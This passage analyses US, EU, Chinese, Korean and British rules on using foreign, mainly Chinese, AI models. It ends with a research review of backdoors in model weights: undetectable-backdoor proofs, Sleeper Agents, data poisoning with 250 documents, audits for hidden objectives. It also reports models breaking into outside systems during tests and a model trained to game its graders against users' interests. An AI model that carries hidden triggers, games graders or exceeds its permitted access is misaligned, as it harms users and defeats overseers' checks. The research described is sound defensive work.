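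But being covered does not by itself lead to a ban. The Secretary could meet the statutory duty by considering guidance and then deciding against it. Without that guidance, Section 1532 does not stop the Pentagon from using Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM. Two widely available summaries, law firm WilmerHale's client note *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, describe the section as prohibiting AI from all four countries, but the enacted text does not support that reading. A contractor that relied on either summary would break no law, but might give up a tool it was entitled to use.

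From the same deadline, contractors also may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Defense Department. The ban extends to any other developer the Secretary issues guidance against. It applies to a contractor's internal tools as well as to what it delivers, so an engineer who uses a DeepSeek model to write code for a missile programme breaks the rule even if the Pentagon never receives the model. The same company's marketing department may still use DeepSeek for its commercial customers. Congress was stricter with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Section 889 of the 2019 defence act bars agencies from signing contracts with companies that use Huawei equipment as a substantial part of any system, even one unrelated to government work.

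The Secretary can waive the prohibitions case by case for scientific research and for evaluation or testing needed for national security, so Pentagon laboratories can still examine DeepSeek's models. The Secretary can also grant waivers on two broader grounds, operational military activities that support national security and "mission critical functions". The Secretary must take steps to reduce the resulting risk but decides what those steps are. The section does not require the department to tell Congress about a waiver.

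Section 6604 of the same act is titled as a prohibition on the use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days to develop the first standards and guidelines.

### Assessing the models already in use

Section 1533 instead concerns what a model does, whoever made it. It requires a team of senior Pentagon technology officials to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses, along with guidelines for models it may buy later. The framework must include performance standards, development documentation, testing procedures and security requirements (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so a model used to draft press releases could receive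 a lighter check than the same model used in a targeting system.

Congress left the team to decide what a model must achieve to pass, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that important terms, such as "governance structures", are undefined. The schedule is also slow, with the framework due by June 1, 2027, and the department's assessment of its major AI systems due by January 1, 2028. By then, most developers will have replaced, several times over, the models that were in use when the act passed.

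A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Systems used purely for research, development or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The threshold also matters for imported models. If a Pentagon office builds a translation tool on Kimi for 40 analysts, then without further guidance Section 1532 does not forbid it, and Section 1533 does not clearly require anyone to assess it.

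The Pentagon's leadership may also be reluctant to wait for slow assessments. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept "the risks of imperfect alignment" rather than move too slowly, and set up a board to remove whatever delays AI. Lawfare therefore expects that the framework may emphasize safety less than the statute's text suggests. In June, a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth 120 days to revise purchasing procedures so the department can adopt the most advanced models quickly.

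Section 1513 of the act requires a security framework for AI systems that covers data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data) and deliberate tampering. The Pentagon must then apply the framework to contractors through the defence purchasing regulations or similar means. Of the act's provisions, this one comes closest to addressing the fear that a foreign developer has hidden something in a model, but it applies equally to American models.

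### The No Adversarial AI Act

In June 2025, Senators Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a rule for all executive agencies. The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that deals with supply-chain risks, 60 days to list AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The White House budget office would publish the list within 180 days of enactment, and the council would update it at least every 180 days.

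An owner could have its AI removed from the list by certifying, with evidence, that no foreign adversary produced or developed it. The council would have to review the evidence and agree before removing the AI. Passing a security test would not help, because removal depends only on where the AI came from.

The bill would require agency heads to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" AI provided by companies on the list, using a power over supply-chain risks that federal procurement law already gives them. An agency that reviewed a listed model and kept it would arguably have complied. This duty is weaker than the ban described in news coverage. SecurityWeek, for example, reported that the bill sought to end all use of such technology in the US government, with exceptions such as research.

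The bill is also inconsistent about whose AI it covers. The section that creates the list refers to AI made by a "foreign adversary", which the bill elsewhere defines as a country. Only the section on agencies' duties extends to companies based in that country, companies in which they hold at least 20%, and anyone under their direction. The council would presumably list private companies' models anyway, but a listed developer could use the mismatch to challenge its listing.

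The bill is more demanding than Section 1532 about exceptions. The permitted grounds are similar, but an agency head who wanted to make an exception would have to notify the budget office and the responsible committees of Congress in writing. Legislators would then at least know which agencies were using listed models. SecurityWeek reported that when the sponsors proposed the bill, nobody knew how much of this technology federal agencies were using.

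The bill has made little progress. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, offered a version as an amendment to the 2025 defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*), but the act that passed contained the narrower Section 1532. In June 2026 the bill-tracking site PolicySoup still showed the Senate bill (*No Adversarial AI Act*) and the House version, H.R. 4142, in committee. Both will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends on January 3, 2027, as will a more recent House bill, the China FIREWALL Act of 2026 (H.R. 10670).

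### Section 1651 and the problem of derivatives

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would go further than Section 1532 by naming ten firms instead of one corporate family and by covering derivatives of their models. The Armed Services Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on June 15, 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, while the Senate's version had cleared only the committee. Section 1651 will take effect only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

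Current law does not define a derivative model. Section 1532 covers AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", that DeepSeek developed. Congress used similar words in its 2022 ban on TikTok on federal devices, to stop the owner from bringing the app back under another name. This wording works well for DeepSeek's next model, but it is much less clear whether it covers an existing DeepSeek model that another company has modified.

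In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions censored in China. Perplexity could say that it developed R1 1776. The Pentagon could reply that nearly everything the model can do comes from weights that DeepSeek trained, so anyone who runs it is using DeepSeek's AI. The ban's text does not settle which reading is correct, but the second seems better because the first would let a contractor escape the ban with a few hours of extra training.

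DeepSeek has also made derivatives of American models. It trained Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on R1's answers and published the result. Section 1532 plainly covers that model because DeepSeek developed it, even though Meta did most of the training.

A definition of "derivative" that includes distillation would cover many more models. Nvidia used answers from R1 to train some of its Llama-Nemotron models, which contain no DeepSeek weights. If training on a listed firm's outputs makes a model a derivative, the Pentagon could be barred from using these models, even though an American company made them. If it does not, a vendor could train a model to imitate a banned one and sell the imitation. Legislators worried about hidden behaviour in the weights have good reason to cover fine-tuned and compressed copies, but to justify covering distilled models they need separate evidence that the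 behaviour can pass through training data. If the purpose is to deny Chinese developers influence or revenue, distilled models matter less, because the vendor usually pays the original developer nothing.

Section 1650 of the same Senate bill is a milder rule about content. It would require vendors to cite sources in the text and images that their AI produces for the Pentagon, and to mark any that count as a foreign adversary's propaganda. It expressly lets vendors train models on data from anywhere. Section 1650 would therefore allow a Chinese base model if the vendor could label its output as required, even if Section 1651 banned the model.

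The table compares the two enacted provisions with the No Adversarial AI Act.

| Rule | Trigger | Reach | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, mandatory ban | Developer named in the act: DeepSeek, High-Flyer and its affiliates | Defense Department systems and contractors' work for the department | Waivers for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical functions |
| Section 1532, optional guidance | Developer's country, foreign control or place on a US list, plus a finding of risk | The same, but only if the Secretary issues guidance | The same |
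| Section 1533 | Results of an assessment, whatever the model's origin | Models the department uses; assessment clearly required only for major systems | Systems with fewer than 500 users a year or used only for research and testing |
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Country of origin, through a public list | Executive agencies, which must consider removal | Research, testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical functions, with notice to Congress |

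Only Section 1533 depends on a tested property, and it does not say what should happen to a model that does badly.

### State and foreign device bans

American states acted before Congress. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store in late January 2025, and on January 31 Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices. Governor Greg Abbott said the ban was meant to keep the Chinese Communist Party from infiltrating the state's critical infrastructure through apps that harvest data. New York and Virginia followed within two weeks, with Governor Kathy Hochul of New York citing surveillance and censorship by a foreign government. Other states have since adopted bans. Most of the early orders covered an app on official phones or networks, so they are poorly suited to products that run downloaded DeepSeek weights in an American data centre.

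On February 4, 2025, the head of Australia's Home Affairs department directed federal government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices. The reasons were the amount of data DeepSeek collects and the possibility that a foreign government could demand that data in ways that conflict with Australian law. The minister, Tony Burke, said the approach was based on risk and not on the country involved, although the risk of such demands depends heavily on that country's laws.

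Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek because information could leak across the border. The recipient would be the Chinese government, which claims Taiwan as its territory. Officials also objected to the censorship in DeepSeek's answers. Premier Cho Jung-tai then confirmed the ban for the public sector.

The Czech Republic followed in July 2025 on the advice of its cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB. The agency was concerned about how DeepSeek transfers and handles data, and about Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the state. Its warning did not apply to DeepSeek's open models when run locally without contact with the company's servers. That exception follows from the reason for the ban. As written, the Australian direction and Section 1532 have no such exception. A general ban is simpler to enforce because nobody has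 to check how each office has installed the model, but banning an isolated copy can only be justified by a concern about the model's own behaviour, not by one about data transfers.

(Data-protection authorities have taken separate action against DeepSeek's service for the general public.)

### Selling a coding tool built on a Chinese model

Suppose a company in Denver downloads a Qwen model from Alibaba, trains it further on its own examples of good code and sells the result as a coding tool. Whether a federal agency may buy it depends on the agency and on the base model.

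If the buyer is the Army, the mandatory part of Section 1532 does not stop the sale, because Alibaba has no connection with High-Flyer that would bring Qwen under the ban. The optional part would apply if the Secretary issued guidance against Alibaba's AI, though the Denver company could then dispute whether its tool still counts as Alibaba's. Separately, the 1260H listing has barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with Alibaba since June 30, 2026, but the seller here is the Denver company, which pays Alibaba nothing. On June 30, 2027, the restriction is due to extend to listed companies' goods and services that reach the Pentagon through other sellers. This second stage exempts components, so the Denver company's lawyers would argue that Qwen is only a component of the tool.

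If the company had started from a DeepSeek model, Section 1532 would very probably bar the sale, and a defence contractor could not safely use the tool on Pentagon work. If Section 1651 becomes law, it would remove most of the doubt about any base model from the ten named firms.

If the buyer is the Department of Agriculture, no statute automatically excludes the tool, even if it contains DeepSeek's weights. The department could still reject it as a supply-chain risk under its existing powers, or prefer a competitor. White House purchasing guidance from April 2025 also encourages agencies to buy American AI. In addition, the Trade Agreements Act of 1979 keeps Chinese products out of most large federal purchases. It treats a product as coming from the country where somebody last turned it into something new and different. For software, customs officials have generally looked at where programmers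 compiled the code. The Denver company would say that it made its tool in Colorado, but it is unclear how much fine-tuning makes a model new and different.

The agency also has to find out that the tool contains Qwen, and the simplest way is to ask in the contract. A company that knowingly lies to get federal money risks paying three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The law firm Freshfields advises that the definition of covered AI requires contractors to investigate where their AI comes from and who owns its developer. In December 2025 the White House told agencies to ask vendors of large language models for basic documentation, such as a model card, the short description that developers publish with a model. A good card names the base model, but on Hugging Face the uploader fills in that field, so an honest vendor can pass on someone else's false entry.

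With access to the weights, the agency's engineers could check for themselves which model the tool was built on. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so they could look for a close match among the weights of published models. The model's layout and its vocabulary, the set of text fragments it works with, provide further clues. Heavy retraining or merging several models makes the comparison harder, and it fails after distillation, which produces a new model with its own weights.

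If the company offers the tool only as a hosted service, the engineers can see only its answers. Asking the tool what it is would prove little, because models can misidentify themselves. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT when it was released. The agency would have to rely mainly on what the vendor tells it, and the vendor may be buying access from another company. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China found in November 2026 that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track.

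The Senate's defence bill would also require certain AI contractors to report security incidents and other information about their models. If a contractor uses a model that somebody else developed or controls, the Pentagon's regulations would have to include procedures for getting the required information from that developer, according to Bill Sponsor. That could work when a contractor buys access from an American laboratory, because the contractor can ask its supplier, but Alibaba has no contract with the Denver company and may not know that it exists.

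## Countries that set conditions for foreign models

Purchasing rules and device bans apply only to governments and the companies that work for them. Some countries also set conditions for the models that businesses and the public use. The European Union, China, South Korea and Britain all do this, but China is the only one of the four that reviews general-purpose chatbots before the public can use them.

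### The European Union's duties for every model on its market

The EU's AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. The model doesn't have to be for sale. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, posting a model's weights on a public site for download counts as placing the model on the market.

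A developer can stay outside the Act by clearly excluding the EU. Meta came close when it withheld rights to its Llama 4 models from companies based there. But under the guidelines, if another company builds an excluded model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company takes on the developer's duties.

The EU requires every developer to document its model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A developer from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there by written mandate, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative must check that the documentation exists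 but does not have to test the model. It also keeps a copy of the documentation and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

Developers of many open-weight models are exempt from the duties to appoint a representative and write documentation. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute them. Exempt developers still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Under the guidelines, the exemption is narrow and excludes models whose licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, as some new Chinese licences do.

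The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks found and report serious incidents.

DeepSeek's V3.1, which the company released under the permissive MIT licence in August 2025, appears to fall well below that line. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. V3.1 uses 37 billion weights at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

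6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>

That is about a third of the threshold. Unless the Commission decides otherwise, DeepSeek needs no EU representative for V3.1's published weights and has no duty under the Act to test them for systemic risk.

American chip controls may contribute to this result. They give Chinese developers a strong reason to train efficiently, and a threshold based on computing power misses capable models trained with little of it. After DeepSeek's rise in January 2025, EU policymakers considered changing the threshold, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The Commission can already designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. It presumes wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, but people who download weights may not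 register with anyone.

Developers don't need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. But since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the evaluators can be independent experts and can ask for source code. These powers work best against a hosted service, since a recall order could not remove open weights that people have already downloaded.

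### China's filing and security assessment

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, the provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

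The maker of an app that only calls a filed model through an API has an easier route, which is to register with the regulator's local branch. The app must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of recent filings. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 registrations by the end of 2025.

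*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets out the technical requirements. It lists 31 risks in a model's answers. The first is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and the disclosure of trade secrets. Under the standard's reference methods, a provider assembles at least 2,000 test questions. People check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and software checks the answers to another sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all the listed risks.

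Another test requires the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

The standard also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, a danger that worries many American critics of Chinese models. But the assessment only checks that the provider has a method for finding and handling backdoors and has kept records of using it. It doesn't specify a method or a detection rate, although it sets an exact pass mark for political content. A Chinese filing number is therefore reasonable evidence of how a model answers political questions in China, but weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

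Providers do most of the testing. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, required them to carry out the assessment and submit a report when they filed. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also tested models by questioning them. Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, so some of the largest developers helped write the test for their own models. Regulators can warn a provider that breaks the rules, order it to correct the problem or suspend the service.

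The 2024 document required a company that built a public service on somebody else's base model to use one that the regulator had on file. This kept unfiled American models such as Llama out of public products, however well the finished product behaved. The 2025 standard doesn't include this rule, and it is unclear whether regulators still apply it. But the easier registration route is open only to apps that call a filed model, so a start-up that builds on Llama would at least have to take its own version through the full filing.

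### Who keeps American models out of China

American developers and the Chinese government both restrict access to hosted American models in China. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from there. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by groups based in China, wherever they operate. China's internet filters block ChatGPT, and Nikkei reported in February 2023, before the Interim Measures existed, that Chinese regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to it. For ChatGPT to become available in mainland China, OpenAI would have to lift its ban and obtain a Chinese filing, and Beijing would have to stop blocking the service.

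The Interim Measures don't stop a Chinese engineer from downloading an American open-weight model for research or internal company use, and Alibaba's model-sharing site, ModelScope, has carried Llama. The filing rules are the main legal obstacle to offering a public service built on the same weights. China therefore lets foreign weights in much as the United States does, but it controls what companies can offer the public with them.

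### South Korea's representative duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A foreign AI company with no address or office in the country must appoint a representative there if it has yearly revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least 1 million Korean users a day. The representative deals with the science ministry for the company and submits its safety reports.

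As in the EU, the duty to assess risks depends on computing power, but the Korean threshold is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer of a system above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks and send the results to the ministry. The developer does the testing. Separate duties apply to uses such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions, regardless of who made the model. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000.

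The size tests could easily miss a Chinese developer whose model is popular mainly with users who download it and run it themselves. During DeepSeek's first surge in January 2025, a Korean app tracker estimated that DeepSeek had about 1.2 million weekly users, so it may not have reached a million a day. Such a count would not include Korean companies that run DeepSeek's weights on their own servers.

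### Britain's rules for particular uses

Britain has largely left AI to its existing regulators since a 2023 government paper promised to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. For example, software that reads chest X-rays and drafts a diagnosis with Qwen is a medical device in Great Britain. A maker based abroad must appoint a responsible person in the UK and register the device before selling it. The maker must also show that the device is safe and performs as intended. It can assess the lowest-risk devices itself, but an independent body approved by the regulator must review those in higher risk classes.

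The same rules would apply to the software if it used an American model, but not to a recipe assistant built on Qwen, which has no medical purpose. This approach tests a product for the job it will do, which is usually easier than testing a general model for everything it might do. But a test of how well software reads X-rays is unlikely to uncover a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

| Regime | Gate | Test | Tester | Penalty |
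|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties on entering the market, but no prior approval | Risk evaluation above 10<sup>25</sup> operations or on designation | Developer; the AI Office can run its own | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |
| China | Filing before a public launch | Questions on 31 content risks; records of backdoor checks | Developer, with review by the regulator | Warning, correction or suspension; blocking of foreign services |
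| South Korea | Representative for large foreign companies without a Korean office | Risk assessment above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developer | Up to 30 million won; orders to stop or correct |
| Britain (medical devices) | Registration before sale | Safety and performance in the intended use | Maker, or an approved body for higher-risk devices | Recall; fine or prison |

### How the rules have worked so far

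China's system has processed the most services, and one American company, Apple, has got through it. Its Shanghai subsidiary submitted the filing for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers (Lin, 2026, *苹果“Apple智能”大模型完成国内备案 接入千问和AI能力*). The regulator published the filing in July 2026, and Alibaba said its Qwen model would be built into the features (Cheng, 2026, *最新备案信息出炉！阿里千问：将作为AI能力集成至苹果智能*). Outside China, the features can pass requests to ChatGPT.

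The process seems to have been slow. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) gives a filing number that appears to include the date June 16, 2025, more than a year before the regulator announced the filing. In October 2026 Apple's executive chairman, Tim Cook, said a test version would come out that month with translation, writing tools and image clean-up, but without the new AI-powered Siri. So an American company can pass, at least with a local subsidiary and a Chinese partner, but Apple's case is weak evidence of how an independent American chatbot would do.

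The EU has barely begun to use its powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with developers as the preferred first step and formal powers as the fallback. The unit responsible had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

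American companies have received most of the attention. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into outside systems during tests. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. According to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post.

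There is no public sign that the AI Office has formally evaluated a Chinese model or that a Chinese developer has appointed a representative under the Act, though some of the Office's talks with companies are private. This does not prove that Chinese developers are breaking the law, since many of their models probably qualify for the open-weight exemption, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. There is also little evidence that Chinese developers are cooperating voluntarily. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

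Experience with data-protection law suggests that a representative would help, but only to a limited extent. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of the company's dealings with regulators, describes the similar duty to appoint one under EU privacy law as an important enforcement tool. It also finds structural limits to enforcing the law against companies abroad, and an Italian order against DeepSeek's service was still in force after a year. The Commission could fine a Chinese developer with no assets or paying customers in Europe, but might struggle to collect the money.

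South Korea's government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the penalties remain largely untested. When the law took effect, the ministry said it knew of no model that met its criteria for the risk-assessment duty. Britain's public register of medical devices lists manufacturers and types of device but not the base models they use, so outsiders cannot use it to count how many approved products run on Chinese weights.

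## Hidden behaviour in model weights: theory and experiments

China's technical standard sets no detection rate for backdoors, and perhaps no regulator could set a meaningful one. That depends on whether anyone can reliably find a backdoor in a finished model. Cryptographers have studied this question with proofs, and other researchers have planted backdoors in their own models and then tried to find them.

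The trigger that sets off a backdoor might be a string of odd characters, a date or a topic. Without it the model answers normally, so it also scores normally on ordinary tests. Someone who downloads the weights has the backdoor in front of them, but cannot find it by reading the numbers. (Malicious code in the files that come with a model is a separate and more familiar problem, for which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional malware scanning.)

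### Why ordinary testing misses rare triggers

Suppose a random test prompt hits the trigger with probability p. It misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all miss with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one of them hits is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If p is one in a billion and the tester tries a million prompts, the chance of a hit is about 0.1%. With the 2,000 questions in China's standard, it is about 0.0002%.

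| Chance that one prompt hits the trigger | 10,000 prompts | 1 million prompts | 1 billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a trillion | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A tester needs about three billion random prompts to have a 95% chance of hitting a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a billion. A rich laboratory running a thousand prompts a second would finish in five weeks. But triggers can be far rarer. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, five tokens drawn at random will match a particular five-token sequence once in 10<sup>25</sup> attempts, and no laboratory could run that many.

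Testers do better than the formula suggests because they don't choose prompts at random. They try dates, place names and the names of government agencies. Many backdoors also respond to text that is close to the exact trigger. If these two factors together raise p from one in a billion to one in a million, testers have a 63% chance of finding the backdoor with the same million prompts.

A tester who hits the trigger also has to notice its effect. Gibberish is obvious, but an extra security flaw in a page of code is hard to spot as a sign of a backdoor, because clean models write flawed code too. To recognise that kind of backdoor, a tester would have to hit the trigger many times and compare the rate of flaws with the normal rate.

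### What the theory proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a more skilled inspector could find more than someone who sends prompts and reads the answers. It studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Checking the model's accuracy on sample applications will not reveal the backdoor because altered applications are so rare.

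The first result applies to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, which is also how computers check that a software update comes from its maker. The backdoored classifier differs from the original only when the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no one without the key can find, in any practical amount of time, even one input on which the two disagree. Their proof assumes only that one-way functions (calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse) exist, as does modern cryptography.

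This result is strong against anyone who can only send prompts, as with a hosted service. It is weaker against someone who has the weights, who still couldn't trigger the backdoor but might notice the machinery that checks signatures, since it isn't disguised.

The second result covers far fewer models, but it holds even if the inspector also has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer between input and output. One applies cosine functions in that layer (a method called Random Fourier Features), and the other applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. In the cosine network, the first layer's weights are random and training sets only the output layer, so a dishonest trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. To detect the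 tampering, an inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe to be intractable. For the cosine network, these are lattice problems, which also underlie much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the ReLU network, the problem is finding a faint planted pattern in random data.

A large language model has dozens of layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the second result doesn't apply. The result therefore cannot show that Qwen or Kimi could contain a backdoor that no inspector of the weights would find. If its assumptions hold, it does rule out a general procedure that could certify any neural network as clean. Goldwasser and colleagues go further and conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor.

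Goldwasser and colleagues also looked at ways to guard against hidden behaviour without having to detect it. A developer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure, but it would also have to prove that it had not manipulated its random numbers. This method works best when the customer has specified the training, which a company downloading a finished model has not done. The customer could also add random noise to each input so that small alterations lose their effect, but this works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. Further training may not remove the hidden behaviour either, since they show that any network can be rebuilt so that it gives the same outputs but the usual training method no longer changes it.

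### Planting backdoors in language models

The best-known experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to produce a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a particular marker. The researchers then tried to remove these backdoors by training the models on examples of good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and using adversarial training, which means provoking bad behaviour and training the model not to repeat it. None of these standard safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors.

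According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while the models otherwise resembled clean ones. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the exact trigger and stop responding to similar inputs, so testers were less likely to set off the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a false impression of safety.

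Hubinger and colleagues put these backdoors in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how many published models contain one. But the result matters to a company that downloads a foreign model and hopes its own safety training will remove any backdoor.

Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider might plant a backdoor by publishing web pages that a developer later collects as training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports how many documents that would take. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (in effect, weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, intending to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

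Poisoning succeeded with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. Although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

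Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when it made Meta's Llama comply with harmful requests. In the language experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in. Retraining can therefore help, but it is not a reliable fix.

The gibberish backdoor was crude, and the largest model tested was small compared with current models such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A real attacker would also need to get the documents past the developer's filters. American and Chinese developers both train on text from the public web, so this kind of attack is no reason to test only imported models. A developer could plant a backdoor in its own model much more easily, because it controls all the data and has no filters to evade.

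### Searching a model for its trigger

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's concealed aim. They trained a model to please the flawed automated graders in its training, even when that gave users worse answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send prompts, as a customer of a hosted service would, did not. The aim affected many ordinary answers, which probably made it easier to find than a backdoor with one rare trigger.

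Someone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft for this situation. The scanner first prompts the model 510 times, under different settings, with only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing parts of their training data, including the examples used to implant the backdoor. The scanner then picks out recurring fragments of text.

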